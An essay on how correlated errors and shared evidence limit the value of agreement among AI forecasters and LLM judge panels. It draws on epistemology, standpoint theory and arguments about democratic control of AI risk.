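At a correlation of 0.3, 100 judges are worth about three independent ones, and even a million would be worth no more than 3.3 (1/0.3). *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found that such limits tend to be "remarkably low".

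*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across a panel of nine language models. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were unrelated.

Averaging can also make a biased panel look more reliable than it is. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the example of twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgments reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, but it shrinks random error to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel is more consistent than a single judge and almost as biased. If everyone shares a mistake, choosing different judges will not remove it.

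People can agree because they are right as well as because they share a mistake. Astronomers agree on the date of the next eclipse because they are right, and asking one of them is nearly as good as asking twenty. According to the philosopher Zach Barnett, the weight of an agreement depends on whether we should have expected it. If we could be certain in advance that twenty people would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief counts as only one opinion.

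The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe everything the guru says, and argued that the followers add no evidence. In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady objects that the principle behind this example isn't generally true. Followers who compared several gurus before choosing one seem to add some evidence, because their choice is evidence about the guru. An engineer who adopts Cotra's forecast after reading ten others is in a similar position.

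Nobody seems to have measured ρ for people who forecast transformative AI. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) studies what to do when the correlation between sources is unknown. In a choice between two actions with two possible states of the world, the strategy with the best guaranteed result uses one source and ignores the rest. That strategy is too cautious for most purposes because it assumes the worst possible correlation. Researchers could roughly estimate ρ from the tournament questions already scored, by checking how often people in the same group erred in the same direction.

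### What would raise or lower the correlation?

Experts often make similar mistakes because they use similar information. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled five possible causes of correlation between judges and found that a central one was correlation among the pieces of information they used. Many AI forecasters rely on METR's measurements and Epoch AI's index, so a flaw in either could bias their forecasts in the same direction. Shared funders, friends and forums probably raise the correlation further, as does reading other people's forecasts before making one's own.

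The correlation should fall if people write down their forecasts before comparing them, or start from different evidence, such as hospital productivity instead of benchmark scores. Broomell and Budescu also found that an extra judge typically helps more than an extra piece of information, so adding people can be worthwhile even if they share some evidence.

A few outsiders can add more to a combined judgment than many insiders, unless they know much less about AI. Suppose 90 members of one community have errors with a correlation of 0.5, and ten outsiders have errors with a correlation of 0.1. If everyone is equally accurate, the 90 insiders are worth 2.0 independent judges and the ten outsiders 5.3. But if the outsiders know less about AI and their errors have three times the variance, they are worth only 1.8 independent judges who are each as accurate as an insider.

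### Would a more diverse field find more mistakes?

The formula ignores the possibility that people correct one another. The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), argued that science becomes more objective when people with different assumptions criticise one another, because a community can't easily see what all its members take for granted. She proposed four conditions for this to work:

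1. There are recognised places to publish criticism.
2. The community changes its beliefs in response to good criticism.
3. Members share public standards for judging arguments.
4. Intellectual authority is roughly equal, allowing for differences in knowledge, and doesn't depend on wealth or power.

The AI safety community can discuss criticism quickly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that LessWrong hosts detailed discussions, while even the quickest conferences take about three months. The community's response to criticism is mixed. The *AI 2027* team paid titotal a reward for finding mistakes, but other critics have lost friends and collaborators.

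The debate looks weaker on standards and equality. Of the ten alignment papers that Navaie examined, four reported worst-case or adversarial results and only one met the test for transparency. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough to get in. Conventional computer science has problems too, since overworked academics increasingly use ChatGPT to write their peer reviews.

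A community can meet all of Longino's conditions and still be wrong, if nobody has the evidence that would expose the mistake. People can also abuse openness to criticism, as tobacco companies did when they paid for research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. Longino's allowance for differences in knowledge lets a community stop answering critics who ignore its replies, but insiders will usually decide who those critics are.

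Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed standpoint theory, which offers a stronger argument for diversity. It holds that people with less power can be better placed to see how a society works, because they have to understand both their own lives and the institutions that govern them. They have to think critically about their position to gain this insight.

The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, for example, found as a student at MIT that face-detection software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces by gender. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but did not exceed 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

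Critics of standpoint theory object that women, or poor people, disagree among themselves, so no one can speak for the whole group. Whether a group's experience gives it an advantage also depends on the question. Being poor gives no obvious insight into whether the returns parameter is above 1. But forecasts of economic transformation depend on how quickly workplaces adopt AI, and a nurse may know more than a software engineer about what would slow adoption in a hospital.

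### Who should decide which risks to accept?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the best-known case for opening up the study of existential risk. They argued that the field is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism that seeks the greatest total wellbeing. These values affect what counts as a disaster. If humanity survived comfortably for a million years but never developed advanced technology, the approach could count that as an existential catastrophe, though many people would be content with such a future.

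Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to separate the study of how extinction might happen from the question of which futures are desirable. They also called for a more varied group of researchers and for democratic control over policy recommendations, partly because they feared that governments could use warnings of extinction to justify dangerous measures.

One objection is that people don't need any of these values to fear extinction. Researchers' unusual values also don't affect how likely AI is to escape human control. Democratic control is difficult because voters may know little about AI, and foreigners and future generations can't vote on decisions that could kill them or prevent their birth. These are reasons to design the democratic process carefully, and they apply at least as much to company boards.

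Cremer and Kemp are most convincing about who should decide which risks to accept. Suppose engineers estimate that a planned nuclear plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious leak each year. A vote among the town's residents would be a bad way to check that figure. But the engineers have no special authority to decide that the residents should accept the risk in return for cheaper electricity. The residents deserve a say even if they can't improve the estimate.

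Someone could think the AI safety community's estimates are excellent and still object to a few companies taking the risks of AI on behalf of eight billion people. A more diverse group of forecasters wouldn't remove that objection, because forecasters have no more right than engineers to consent for everyone else.

Facts and values are hard to separate completely. A regulator that requires only weak evidence of danger before stopping a model will catch more dangerous models and delay more safe ones. How much evidence to require depends on how bad each mistake would be, which is partly a question of values. The European code of practice names four risks that every company must examine, and choosing those four was also partly a value judgement.

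### Do the same problems affect the sceptics?

The sceptics are also a selected group. An economist who becomes convinced that superintelligence is five years away may leave for an AI company or a safety organisation, so those who remain in universities are more likely to be unconvinced. An AI ethics researcher who begins to worry about extinction may also change fields. Agreement among economists or ethicists that the forecasts are exaggerated is therefore weaker evidence than it would be without this selection.

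Sceptics also share evidence. Thorstad and Charles Jones draw on the same kind of research-productivity data. Jones helped to produce this data, and Erdil and colleagues found it surprisingly weak. Economists tend to learn the same growth models and test them on the same GDP figures, which come from a period when no machine could do most human work.

Money and careers can influence sceptics as well. Foundations pay for research on AI's present harms, publishers pay for books that attack the industry, and investors in AI companies may profit if governments dismiss the dangers. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded reports had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A similar study could compare the conclusions of papers on AI funded by safety donors, AI companies and public research agencies.

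These problems affect some groups less than others. Most AI researchers chose their field for reasons unrelated to an intelligence explosion, and superforecasters earned that name by forecasting accurately on other subjects. Their opinions are therefore more independent of the Singularity debate than those of its leading believers and critics. But many of them have thought little about it, and both groups underestimated recent progress in AI.
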